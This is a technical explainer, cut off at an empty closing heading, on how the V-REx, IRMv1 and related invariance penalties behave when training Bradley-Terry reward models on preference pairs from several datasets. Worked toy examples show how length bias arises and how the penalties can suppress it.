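# V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr penalties for reward models trained on pairwise preferences from several sources

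## Why would a reward model be penalised for doing better on one preference dataset than on another?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. To train one, developers show an annotator (a person or another language model) two responses to the same prompt, record which one the annotator picks, and fit the reward model to many thousands of these preference pairs. They then train a language model to write responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model scores responses higher just for being longer, the language model will learn to write longer ones.

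The preference pairs used to train a reward model rarely come from one source. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, describes a mixture of ten datasets with about 849,000 pairs in total. Four are labelled from human judgements, including one that uses Reddit votes, and the other six by OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. A cue that predicts the annotators' choices well in one dataset may predict them poorly in another, or predict the opposite choice. Invariant learning, a branch of machine learning, uses these differences as information. Three of its methods, V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr, add a penalty to the training objective that grows when a model behaves differently on different datasets. These methods are usually applied to ordinary prediction, where a model labels one input at a time, and the different structure of preference pairs changes what the penalties do.

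### From a comparison to a loss

Write x for the prompt, a₁ and a₂ for the two responses, and r(x, a) for the score of a response. The difference Δ = r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) is the margin. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into a probability:

P(annotator prefers a₁) = σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Real annotators also get tired, misread instructions and disagree about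 values, so Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends treating the model as a local approximation with a simple loss.

That loss is the negative log-likelihood. Let the label y be 1 if the annotator preferred a₁ and 0 if the annotator preferred a₂. The pairwise loss is

ℓ = −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Because 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), this loss equals −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), the form most papers use. Its derivative with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) − y, the predicted probability minus the observed label.

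Suppose now that the score is linear in some features of the prompt and response, r(x, a) = w · φ(x, a). The gradient with respect to the weights is then

∇ℓ = (σ(Δ) − y) · (φ(x, a₁) − φ(x, a₂)).

This is logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, a reduction that Sun and colleagues trace to work from 1973. It also applies to practical reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a typical reward model as computing its score from the network's internal state at the end of the response. If φ is that state and the output layer is linear, the formula holds exactly for that layer. For deeper weights, the gradients of the two scores replace the two feature vectors. Anything the two responses have in common cancels out of the gradient, and a pair that the model already predicts confidently and correctly barely changes the weights.

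### Why the model has no intercept

Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the margin between two responses unchanged, because (r(x, a₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, a₂) + c(x)) = r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂). Zhao states this as a proposition, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) likewise observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data identify differences between rewards but not their absolute level.

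An ordinary logistic regression has an intercept, a constant inside σ that lets it match the overall share of positive labels. A reward model cannot have one, because a constant added to every score cancels, as above, and a constant added to the margin would favour whichever response came first in the pair. Swapping the two responses should only flip the sign of the margin. The loss does depend on the reward scale, the overall size of the margins, because doubling every score doubles every margin without changing any rankings.

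Because there is no intercept, a reward model that gives every response to a prompt the same score has the same average loss on every dataset, clean or noisy, which matters once a penalty is added. All its margins are 0, so it predicts σ(0) = 1/2 for every pair, and the loss on each pair is −log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.693, whichever response the annotator chose. In ordinary classification, a constant prediction generally has different losses on two datasets with different shares of positive labels.

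### Sources and shortcuts

A source is one preference dataset or labelling effort, known as an "environment" or "domain" in the invariant-learning literature. The source risk R_e is the average pairwise loss on source e. Pooled training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all pairs, regardless of source. This is the average of the source risks, weighted by the number of pairs in each source.

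A shortcut is a feature whose link with the label changes from source to source. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) contrasts it with a stable feature, which stays predictive in every source. Work on reward models often uses the word more broadly. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies it to any spurious attribute that earns high reward, such as verbosity, an agreeable tone or sycophancy. The narrower definition suits invariant learning because it doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts. Ye and colleagues point out that annotations of spurious attributes are hard to get for preference data, but anyone who merges several datasets knows which dataset each pair came from.

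Length fits the narrower definition. These are six of the ten datasets in *RLHF Workflow*, with mean response lengths in tokens (the word pieces that language models process):

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 93,301 | 173.6 | 88.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 279.5 | 211.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 26,874 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
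| Capybara | 14,811 | 348.4 | 401.9 |
| OpenOrca | 6,926 | 165.4 | 260.5 |

On average, the chosen response is about twice as long as the rejected one in SHP, but more than a third shorter in OpenOrca.

A few very long responses can skew mean lengths, so the share of pairs in which the longer response wins is a better guide. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 58% for a test set drawn from Anthropic's HH data. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports 73% for the MultiPref dataset, counting only judgements in which one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Curation can also change the share. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), the chosen response is the shorter one in 40.3% of an initial pool of 155,000 human preference pairs. After TracIn, an automatic method for selecting training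 data, cuts the pool to a tenth, the chosen response is the shorter one in 80.6% of pairs. The link between length and preference therefore depends on how the dataset was assembled as well as on what annotators like.

### Two sources that agree about quality and disagree about length

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows what pooled training does with such a feature. It assumes stronger links between length and preference than those just quoted, so that the effect is easy to see.

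Sources A and B contain the same number of pairs. In both, the label, which records the response the annotator chose, agrees with true quality in 75% of pairs. The chosen response is the longer one in 90% of pairs in A and 80% in B. Given the label, quality and length are independent. The reward model has two features, quality and length. Their differences within a pair are q, which is +1 if the first response is better and −1 if it is worse, and l, which is +1 if the first response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The margin is Δ = w_q q + w_l l.

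The two features are independent given the label, so their evidence adds in log-odds and the best weight for each can be computed separately. The weight for quality is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10 in either source. The weight for length would be log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 on A alone and log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 on B alone. The longer response wins 85% of the time in the pooled data, so pooled training gives length a weight of log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73.

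To see why training gives length a positive weight, start from a model that uses only quality, with w_q = log 3 and w_l = 0. The gradient of the source risk with respect to the length weight is −0.30 on A and −0.225 on B, so raising the length weight lowers the loss on both sources. The sources differ only in the length weight at which the loss stops falling.

The resulting model gives more weight to length than to quality, so it ranks the longer response first whenever the two conflict. This is correct as a prediction of the training labels, because annotators chose the longer response in 65% of the pooled pairs where the better response is shorter, and the model assigns it exactly that probability. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same situation in a real reward model trained on the Skywork preference dataset, where surface cues predict the chosen response. The loss does not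 depend on why a cue is predictive. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a feature common to a large share of the chosen responses can gain weight everywhere, including on pairs where it is irrelevant.

Trouble comes with data in which length and preference part company. Let source C be one where the longer response wins half the time, and D one where it wins only 20% of the time, with quality as informative as before. Each cell gives the source risk, with the share of pairs ranked as the annotator ranked them in brackets:

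| Reward model | A | B | C (unseen) | D (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.286 (90%) | 0.423 (80%) | 0.834 (50%) | 1.244 (20%) |
| Quality only | 0.562 (75%) | 0.562 (75%) | 0.562 (75%) | 0.562 (75%) |
| Constant reward | 0.693 (ties) | 0.693 (ties) | 0.693 (ties) | 0.693 (ties) |

On C, the pooled model has a higher risk than a model that has learned nothing, because its confident mistakes raise the risk more than its confident successes lower it. Its risk is lower than the quality-only model's only on sources where the longer response is preferred at least about 70% of the time.

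Held-out pairs from A and B would not reveal this, and experiments on real text show the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained Bradley–Terry models on UltraFeedback responses, with labels computed from ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between these two qualities in the training pairs. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated.

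In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in which longer responses win only slightly more often than shorter ones. The models' scores still correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the training pairs by length, accuracy fell on all three datasets, on one of them from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Part of that drop is expected from the example, since a model that stops relying on length loses accuracy wherever the test pairs still favour longer responses. But Singhal and colleagues also allow that length may be a legitimate thing to reward, because longer answers can be more informative, and balancing the dataset removes that signal too.

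### What a penalty adds

In the table, the pooled model's risks on A and B differ by 0.137, entirely because of length, while the quality-only model has no gap. A model is penalised for doing better on one source because, when the sources are otherwise alike, uneven performance is a sign that the model relies on something that varies between them. Measuring the gap doesn't require knowing that length causes it.

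Methods of this family share a template:

minimise Σ_e R_e + λ · (disagreement between sources).

The penalty weight λ (usually written β in papers on V-REx) sets how much disagreement between sources counts relative to the average loss. When λ = 0 and the sources are of equal size, the objective is the same as in pooled training. V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr each use a different quantity as the penalty.

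The quality-only model has a higher risk than the pooled one on both A and B, so a penalty that works worsens the fit to the available data in exchange for better behaviour on sources that nobody has collected yet. Like the quality-only model, the constant reward has no gap between its risks, and only the first term of the template counts against it.

The approach also depends on how the sources differ. Zhao uses a similar toy shortcut to illustrate that when a shortcut agrees with the label equally often in every training source, nothing in the data marks it as unstable. If the longer response had won 85% of the time in both A and B, length would have looked as stable as quality. The opposite problem arises when sources differ for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, such as careless labelling in one of them. Even a model that uses quality alone then has a gap in risk between sources.

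## What does penalising the variance of source losses do to a reward model?

V-REx grew out of a simpler idea, which is to train for the worst source instead of the average one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study this objective under the name group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

minimise max_e R_e.

Minimising the largest source risk limits the risk on any future dataset that is a mixture of the training sources. If a mixture gives source e the weight λ_e, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, its risk is Σ_e λ_e R_e, which cannot exceed the largest R_e. The training algorithm keeps a running set of weights, raises the weights of sources with high losses, and takes each gradient step on the weighted loss.

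Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same objective to the pairwise loss. They train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and their groups are populations with different tastes. They also add the group's identity to the prompt so the model can respond differently to each group. That suits their goal, but it would defeat invariant learning, because a reward model given the source of each pair can learn a separate length weight for each source.

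### From the worst source to the variance

In the length example, the longer response wins 90% of the time in source A and 80% in source B. Any model that gives length a positive weight therefore does worse on B than on A, so group DRO fits B alone. The length weight falls from 1.73 under pooled training to log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which is still above the quality weight of 1.10.

Group DRO can't go lower here. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, as the pairwise loss is for a linear reward model, the group DRO solution also minimises a weighted average of the source losses for some fixed set of non-negative weights. In any mixture of A and B, the longer response wins between 80% and 90% of the time. They do use group DRO against shortcuts, but they define the groups by the shortcut itself. For length, that would mean one group of pairs in which the longer response won and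 another in which it lost, so the developer would have to suspect length beforehand.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the weights go below zero. Their minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) minimises the largest value of Σ_e λ_e R_e over all weights that sum to 1 and are no smaller than a chosen λ_min. With m sources, this equals

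(1 − m·λ_min) · max_e R_e + λ_min · Σ_e R_e.

Setting λ_min = 0 gives group DRO. When λ_min is negative, every source except the worst gets weight λ_min, and the worst gets enough weight to bring the total to 1.

Subtracting A from B continues the trend that runs from A to B. Four parts of B minus three parts of A, for instance, has the same risk as a source in which the longer response wins 4 × 80% − 3 × 90% = 50% of the time. The link between quality and the label is the same in both sources, so it stays at 75%. The calculation for the length example gives:

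| Objective | Weight on A | Weight on B | Longer response wins | Resulting length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Group DRO | 0 | 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | −1 | 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −2 | −2 | 3 | 60% | 0.41 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −3 | −3 | 4 | 50% | 0 |

The quality weight is 1.10 in every row. Below −3, the length weight stays at zero because a model that favoured shorter responses would do worse on A than on B, and the two sources would swap weights.

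These extrapolated sources need not be possible datasets. In the opposite combination, four parts of A minus three parts of B, the longer response wins 120% of the time. Krueger and colleagues call such combinations quasiprobability distributions. The risk is still well defined because it is a weighted sum of the risks on A and B.

V-REx replaces the maximum with a variance. In the form that Krueger and colleagues give, it minimises

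Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m), where Var = (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)²

and R̄ is the mean of the source risks. The variance is also half the average squared difference between the risks of two sources, taken over all ordered pairs of sources, including each source with itself. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx, and more effective. Both force the risks to be exactly equal in the limit, as β goes to infinity or λ_min to minus infinity.

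Papers differ on whether the first term is the sum or the mean of the source losses, which matters when copying a value of β. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) generalises V-REx to a mean risk plus a variance, both of which may give the sources unequal probabilities. With m equally probable sources, a β of 10 in the mean form is equivalent to a β of 10m in the sum form. The numbers below use the sum form.

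*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies V-REx to probes used to find the direction of a concept inside a language model, alongside a penalty on the gap between the worst source's loss and the average.

### The gradient as a reweighting of sources

The derivative of the variance with respect to one source risk R_e is (2/m)(R_e − R̄). By the chain rule, the gradient of the V-REx objective is therefore

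Σ_e [1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄)] · ∇R_e.

This is the gradient of a weighted sum of source risks, with weights that change during training. A source at the mean risk has weight 1, a source above the mean has a larger weight, and the weights always sum to m. If a source's risk is more than m/(2β) below the mean, its weight is negative, and gradient descent raises its loss.

For a single pair, a negative weight reverses the direction of the ordinary update but doesn't change its size. On its own, this would lower the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly on pairs the model already gets wrong. The larger positive weight on the other sources keeps the model from unlearning its preferences.

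The pooled model in the length example has risks of 0.286 on A and 0.423 on B, so each is 0.068 from the mean. With two sources, the source weights in the gradient are 1 − 0.068β for A and 1 + 0.068β for B. The weight on A reaches zero at β ≈ 14.6. At β = 20 the weights are about −0.37 and 2.37, and the combined gradient is twice that of a source where the longer response wins 78% of the time. At β ≈ 102 it matches source C, where length is uninformative. These source weights hold only at the start, because the gap between the risks shrinks as the model's weight on length falls, and the source weights move back towards 1. How much of the shortcut remains when training settles depends on β and on when the penalty is introduced.

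Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that raising the risk on the best source is counter-intuitive. They illustrate the effect on Colored MNIST, an image task in which a digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and its colour agrees 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other (the length example uses the same percentages). As β increases, the risk varies less across colour correlations but rises on the training sources.

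### Length against quality

A reward model that uses only quality has the same risk, 0.562, on both sources, A and B, so the variance of its risks is zero. A model that uses only length, with a margin of 1.735, its best value on the pooled data, has risks of 0.336 on A and 0.509 on B. Their mean is 0.423 and their variance is 0.0867² ≈ 0.0075.

Pooled training selects the length-only model, whose two risks sum to 0.845, against 1.125 for the quality-only model. V-REx selects the quality-only model once β × 0.0075 exceeds the difference of 0.279, which requires β to be above about 37. The variance of 0.0075 is so small next to the risks that a developer who tried only β = 1 would conclude that the penalty has no effect.

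Reversing a pair's label changes its pairwise loss by exactly Δ, since −log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + Δ. For a length-only model with weight w, the gap between the sources' losses is therefore (0.9 − 0.8)·w, and the variance is 0.0025w². Doubling all the scores quadruples the penalty. A reward model can thus lower its penalty by shrinking its reward scale as well as by dropping the shortcut. Shrinking the scale to zero makes the reward constant.

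The variance also limits how bad the worst training source can be. *ProME* (2026) proves that for any fixed model and m sources,

max_e R_e ≤ R̄ + √((m − 1) · Var).

With two sources, the bound holds with equality, and for the length-only model it gives 0.4227 + 0.0867 = 0.5094, the risk on B. The bound covers only the sources used to compute the variance, so it doesn't limit the risk on a new dataset.

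Both the worst-source objective and the variance penalty lose their effect if the network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to near-zero loss on the CelebA celebrity photographs and got 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group with or without group DRO. A strong penalty on the size of the weights stopped the networks from fitting every example, and worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues found that long training on Colored MNIST without a penalty drove the variance of the risks towards zero because the network had fitted almost every example. A reward model trained for many passes over its pairs could show equal training risks for the same reason.

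### When equal risks reveal the causes of a label

Krueger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more from equal risks than similar scores on the training sources. Under certain conditions, the model with the lowest risk among all those with exactly equal risks is the one that uses the true causes of the label. They make three assumptions:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the label.
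- Sources differ only by interventions on the inputs. An intervention changes how an input comes about, for example by fixing its value, and leaves alone the process that turns inputs into labels.
- The label is equally predictable at every input, so that even a perfect model has the same expected loss on each. They call this homoskedasticity.

The first theorem in "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" concerns linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error. Suppose the sources include three interventions on each input variable, each fixing it at a different value. Then a model with equal risk in every source must have the causal value for every coefficient. If a variable's coefficient were wrong, the fixed values of that variable that left the risk unchanged would be solutions to a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so the three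 interventions could not all give the same risk.

This theorem does not transfer directly to reward models. The quadratic comes from squared error, and the pairwise loss is not quadratic. The number of sources is also a problem. If each dataset intervened on one variable, ten datasets could supply three interventions each for at most three variables, but the internal state from which a reward model computes its score typically has thousands of coordinates.

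The second theorem holds for any model and any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities. The pairwise loss is one such rule. Among models whose risk is equal across all possible interventions on the inputs, the one with the lowest risk predicts the true probability of the label at every input. The true probabilities give equal risks because every input is equally predictable. Any other model is wrong at some input, so it has a higher risk in the source that contains only that input. But the theorem requires infinitely many sources, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into how equal risks relate to causes.

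### Do preference datasets meet the assumptions?

The assumption about observed causes is partly plausible. A reward model's input includes the prompt and both responses, and so everything in the text that could have influenced the annotator, but it includes nothing about the annotator. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. Expertise then affects both the text and the label, but it is not recorded in the data.

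It is hard to tell how much annotator disagreement comes from unobserved causes. If two annotators consistently disagree, the cause is something unobserved about them, whereas an annotator whose judgements vary from day to day only adds noise. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), separating persistent disagreement from other disagreement requires repeated judgements by the same annotator, which a dataset of anonymous forced choices doesn't contain.

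The assumption that sources differ only by interventions on the inputs is reasonable if one team, following one set of instructions, labels responses from several language models. It fails if Reddit users voted on one dataset and GPT-4 judged another, because the labelling process then differs between sources.

In Colored MNIST the label determines the colour, so colour can't be a cause of the label. Annotators normally see the responses before they choose, so length may be one of their reasons. If annotators in A like long answers more than those in B do, length is a real cause whose strength varies. V-REx would still penalise a model for using it, but the theorems would no longer describe what the penalty recovers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that this kind of taste is common. In samples of pairs on which annotators had disagreed, they attributed 38%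 of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 at least partly to verbosity.

Equal predictability is the least plausible of the three, because under the Bradley–Terry model the lowest possible expected loss on a pair depends on the size of its true margin. That loss is 0.191 for a true margin of 3 and 0.582 for a true margin of 1. All pairs are equally predictable only if their true margins have the same size, as in the length example, where quality takes just two values.

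Two sources can therefore have different noise floors (the lowest risk any model could reach) even with identical annotators. Suppose one source compares responses from a strong model and a weak one, with all true margins equal to 3, and the other compares two samples from the same model, with all true margins equal to 1. The true reward function's losses on the two sources would differ by 0.39, almost three times the gap that length causes in the pooled model. Krueger and colleagues concede that V-REx cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise, and that it can force a model to make equally bad predictions on every source.

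Real datasets differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues classed 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as having diverging preferences, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Part of the difference may come from procedure, since MultiPref annotators compared the two responses directly, while HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

Later theory weakens some of these conditions. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model without requiring particular interventions, if the sources vary enough to rule out every other solution. It also requires only that the causal model have the same average risk in each source, not predictability at every input. But it describes equal average risk as necessary for any method that infers causes from equal risks. For preference data,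 this means that the sources must have equal noise floors. A source with more labelling errors breaks this condition even if its prompts and responses are identical to the others'.

### Risk Variance Penalization

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, had a different objection. MM-REx has a clear meaning as protection against a defined set of extrapolated sources, but V-REx, they argued, did not follow from that framework. They doubted that "risk extrapolation" was even the right name for it. Their alternative, RVP, replaces the variance with its square root, the standard deviation s:

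minimise R̄ + λ · s.

The objective R̄ + λs is exactly the worst-case weighted risk over all source weights that sum to 1 and lie within a distance of λ/√m from equal weights, with negative weights allowed. λ therefore measures how far the extrapolation goes.

With two sources, s is half the gap between the risks, and RVP is the same as MM-REx with λ = 1 − 2λ_min. Group DRO corresponds to λ = 1, and the setting that removes length in the example, λ_min = −3, corresponds to λ = 7. With more sources, MM-REx gives all but the worst source the same weight, while RVP gives each source a weight that depends on how far its risk is from the mean. Xie and colleagues show that for any given set of risks some λ makes the two objectives equal, and they extend this connection to whole families of models when the loss has an upper limit. The pairwise loss has no upper limit unless the developer caps the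 margins.

The square root also changes the gradient. RVP gives source e the weight (1/m)[1 + λ(R_e − R̄)/s]. With two sources, the weights are (1 + λ)/2 on the one with the higher risk and (1 − λ)/2 on the other, however small the gap between their risks. The V-REx weights become more equal as the gap closes, so V-REx pushes less against a shortcut as the shortcut weakens. The expansion by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since the V-REx penalty has no term linear in the shortcut's weight when the sources have equal risk without the shortcut. RVP continues to push against the shortcut until the risks are equal, where its gradient is undefined.

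Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing λ. They treat the m training sources as a random sample from a population of possible sources, and set λ = z/√m, where z is a quantile of the normal distribution. With many sources, R̄ + λs exceeds the average risk over the population with a known probability. For three training sources and z = 1.96, they used λ ≈ 1.13.

For the two sources in the length example, the rule gives λ ≈ 1.39, and the resulting model still weights length (1.27) more than quality (1.10). The rule bounds the average risk on new sources drawn from the same population as A and B, which is much weaker than removing the effect of length. A normal approximation based on two sources is also poor.

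## What does the IRMv1 penalty measure on preference pairs?

V-REx compares losses, so it penalises even the true reward function when one source has harder comparisons than another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is slightly older, compares which predictor works best on each source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a model into features φ, computed from the input, and a predictor w that turns the features into an output. They then pose a problem with two levels:

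minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to: for every source e, no other predictor on the same features has a lower R_e than w.

The constraint means that retraining w on any single source would not improve results on that source. In the length example, features that include length violate the constraint because the best length weight is 2.20 on source A and 1.39 on source B. The best quality weight is 1.10 on both sources, so features that contain only quality satisfy it.

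Solving this exactly is impractical, since each constraint is a training problem of its own. IRMv1 replaces w with a single number s that multiplies the output. Doubling s and halving the features leaves the output unchanged, so s can be fixed at 1, and Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, call this a scaling ambiguity. What remains to check is whether s = 1 is the best scale on every source. For a convex loss, that is true exactly when the derivative of the source risk with respect to s is zero at s = 1. IRMv1 therefore minimises

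Σ_e R_e + λ · Σ_e D_e², where D_e is that derivative on source e.

### The pairwise form

Multiplying every score by s turns each margin Δ into sΔ. The derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to the margin is the predicted probability minus the label, so the chain rule gives (σ(sΔ) − y)Δ for one pair. Setting s = 1 and averaging over the source gives

D_e = E_e[(σ(Δ) − y)Δ],

and the penalty is its square. (Squaring the average of a small batch overestimates it, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the derivatives from two separate batches.)

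If D_e is negative, scaling up all the margins would lower the loss on that source, so the reward model is underconfident there. If D_e is positive, the model is overconfident. The length-only model with a margin of 1.735 predicts that the longer response wins 85% of the time. The longer response actually wins 90% of the time in A, so D_A = 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087. In B it wins 80% of the time, so D_B = +0.087. The quality-only model with a weight of log 3 predicts that the better response wins 75% of the time, which is correct in both sources, so both derivatives are zero.

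The length-only model's two squared derivatives sum to 0.015, so the quality-only model has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 19. This is half the β of 37 required with V-REx, because each derivative here equals the gap between that source's risk and the mean risk, and IRMv1 adds up the squared gaps while V-REx averages them.

The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties differ when one source's comparisons are harder than another's. In the earlier example, where true margins were 3 in one source and 1 in the other, the true reward function's losses differed by 0.39, so its V-REx penalty is positive. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero because its probabilities are correct on both sources.

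### A single average of calibration errors

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the first response wins 90% of the pairs where the model gives it a 90% chance. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects calibration to IRM. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill, when 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may be calibrated overall, but the difference between hospitals suggests that it relies on something unstable. The paper proves that a classifier calibrated on every source is invariant, meaning that a given output implies the same chance of illness on every source. Any invariant classifier can also be calibrated on every source by relabelling its outputs.

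The IRMv1 penalty captures only part of this. D_e averages the calibration error at each margin, multiplied by the margin, so overconfidence on some pairs can cancel underconfidence on others. Because D_e measures only whether the reward scale is right on average for the source, a reward model can have a penalty near zero while its scores, and even its rankings, depend on a shortcut.

The IRMv1 penalty also penalises a model that ranks pairs correctly but has the wrong scale. Halving the quality-only model's weight changes no ranking but gives a derivative of −0.064 on both sources, similar in magnitude to the length-only model's 0.087. Label noise matters for the same reason, since the best-fitting margins are smaller on a source with more flipped labels.

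### The gradient of the whole last layer

If the score is linear in the features, r = w · φ, then D_e = w · ∇R_e, where ∇R_e is the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. The scalar version therefore measures only the part of the gradient that points along w. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a stricter version that penalises the squared length of the whole gradient. This penalty is zero only if no change to any last-layer weight would lower the loss on any source.

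With ten sources and a last layer of 4,096 weights, the scalar version imposes ten equations on 4,096 unknowns, and the stricter version imposes 40,960. But more equations are not always better. The next table applies both versions to the length example, with quality and length as two fixed features, and adds up the penalties on A and B:

| Reward model | Scalar penalty | Last-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|
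| Pooled training | 0.0067 | 0.0041 |
| Length only | 0.0150 | 0.0381 |
| Quality only | 0 | 0.1406 |
| Constant reward | 0 | 0.3750 |

The last-layer version gives the quality-only model a penalty 34 times that of the pooled model, because length is still available as a feature and using it would lower the loss on both sources. This version makes sense only if training can also change the features, so that the network can lower the penalty by removing length from them. Its advantage over the scalar version is that it rules out the constant reward.

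*Moment Alignment* (2025) relates the last-layer penalty to the variance of the gradients across sources, which is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient. The penalty and the variance agree when the average gradient is zero, as it is after pooled training, but can differ a lot otherwise. The variance is lower for the quality-only model (0.0014) than for the pooled one (0.0021) because the gradients from both sources push the quality-only model towards using length, and the variance excludes what the gradients have in common.

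Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for squared and logistic loss, the two versions of IRMv1 accept the same models if the features are unrestricted. If a reward model passes the scalar check, a network could compute that model's score as a single feature, so that the last layer only scales it. The practical difference therefore depends on which features the network has and how training changes them. For a frozen network with a trainable last layer, the table favours the scalar version. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the scalar version this way for text classification, training only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT encoder.

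### A shortcut that passes the scalar check

Kamath and colleagues study a problem with the same structure as the length example. Two features, each +1 or −1, predict a label, but only one predicts it equally well in every source. They focus on odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. This doesn't restrict reward models, because swapping the two responses always reverses the margin. Their logistic loss is also the pairwise loss, so the result applies exactly to reward models.

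In their example, the stable feature (quality) agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the shortcut (length) agrees 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. Four predictors that are odd functions have a derivative of zero on both sources: the constant reward, the quality-only model, and two that use length. One of the two that use length has weights of 2.94 on quality and 2.04 on length, so its margin is 4.98 when the better response is also longer and 0.90 when it is shorter.

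Of the four models, the one with a length weight of 2.04 has the lowest average loss on the training sources, so training with a very large λ selects it. Pooled training gives length a weight of 1.73, so the penalty increases the reliance on length. On a new source where the longer response wins only 10% of the time, the selected model has a risk of 0.522, compared with 0.442 for the pooled model and 0.199 for the quality-only model.

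The model's IRMv1 penalty is zero because its errors cancel. When the better response is shorter, the model gives that response a 71% chance of winning, while the true figure is 68% in the first source and 83% in the second. Small errors of the opposite sign on pairs with much larger margins cancel these errors. Requiring full calibration would rule this model out, but adding more sources of the same kind would not, because the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is zero however often the longer response wins.

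Two things limit the damage on preference data. First, the model weights quality more heavily than length, so it still ranks every pair by quality, and the shortcut affects only its confidence. A language model trained against this reward would still gain from writing longer responses, however. Second, the problem arises only when the stable feature agrees with the label more than about 92.3% of the time. At 75%, as in the original length example, only the quality-only model and the constant reward pass. Given how much annotator disagreement Zhang and colleagues found, few human-labeled datasets are probably clean enough for the problem to arise, though those labeled by a single language model might be.

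### More shortcuts than sources can rule out

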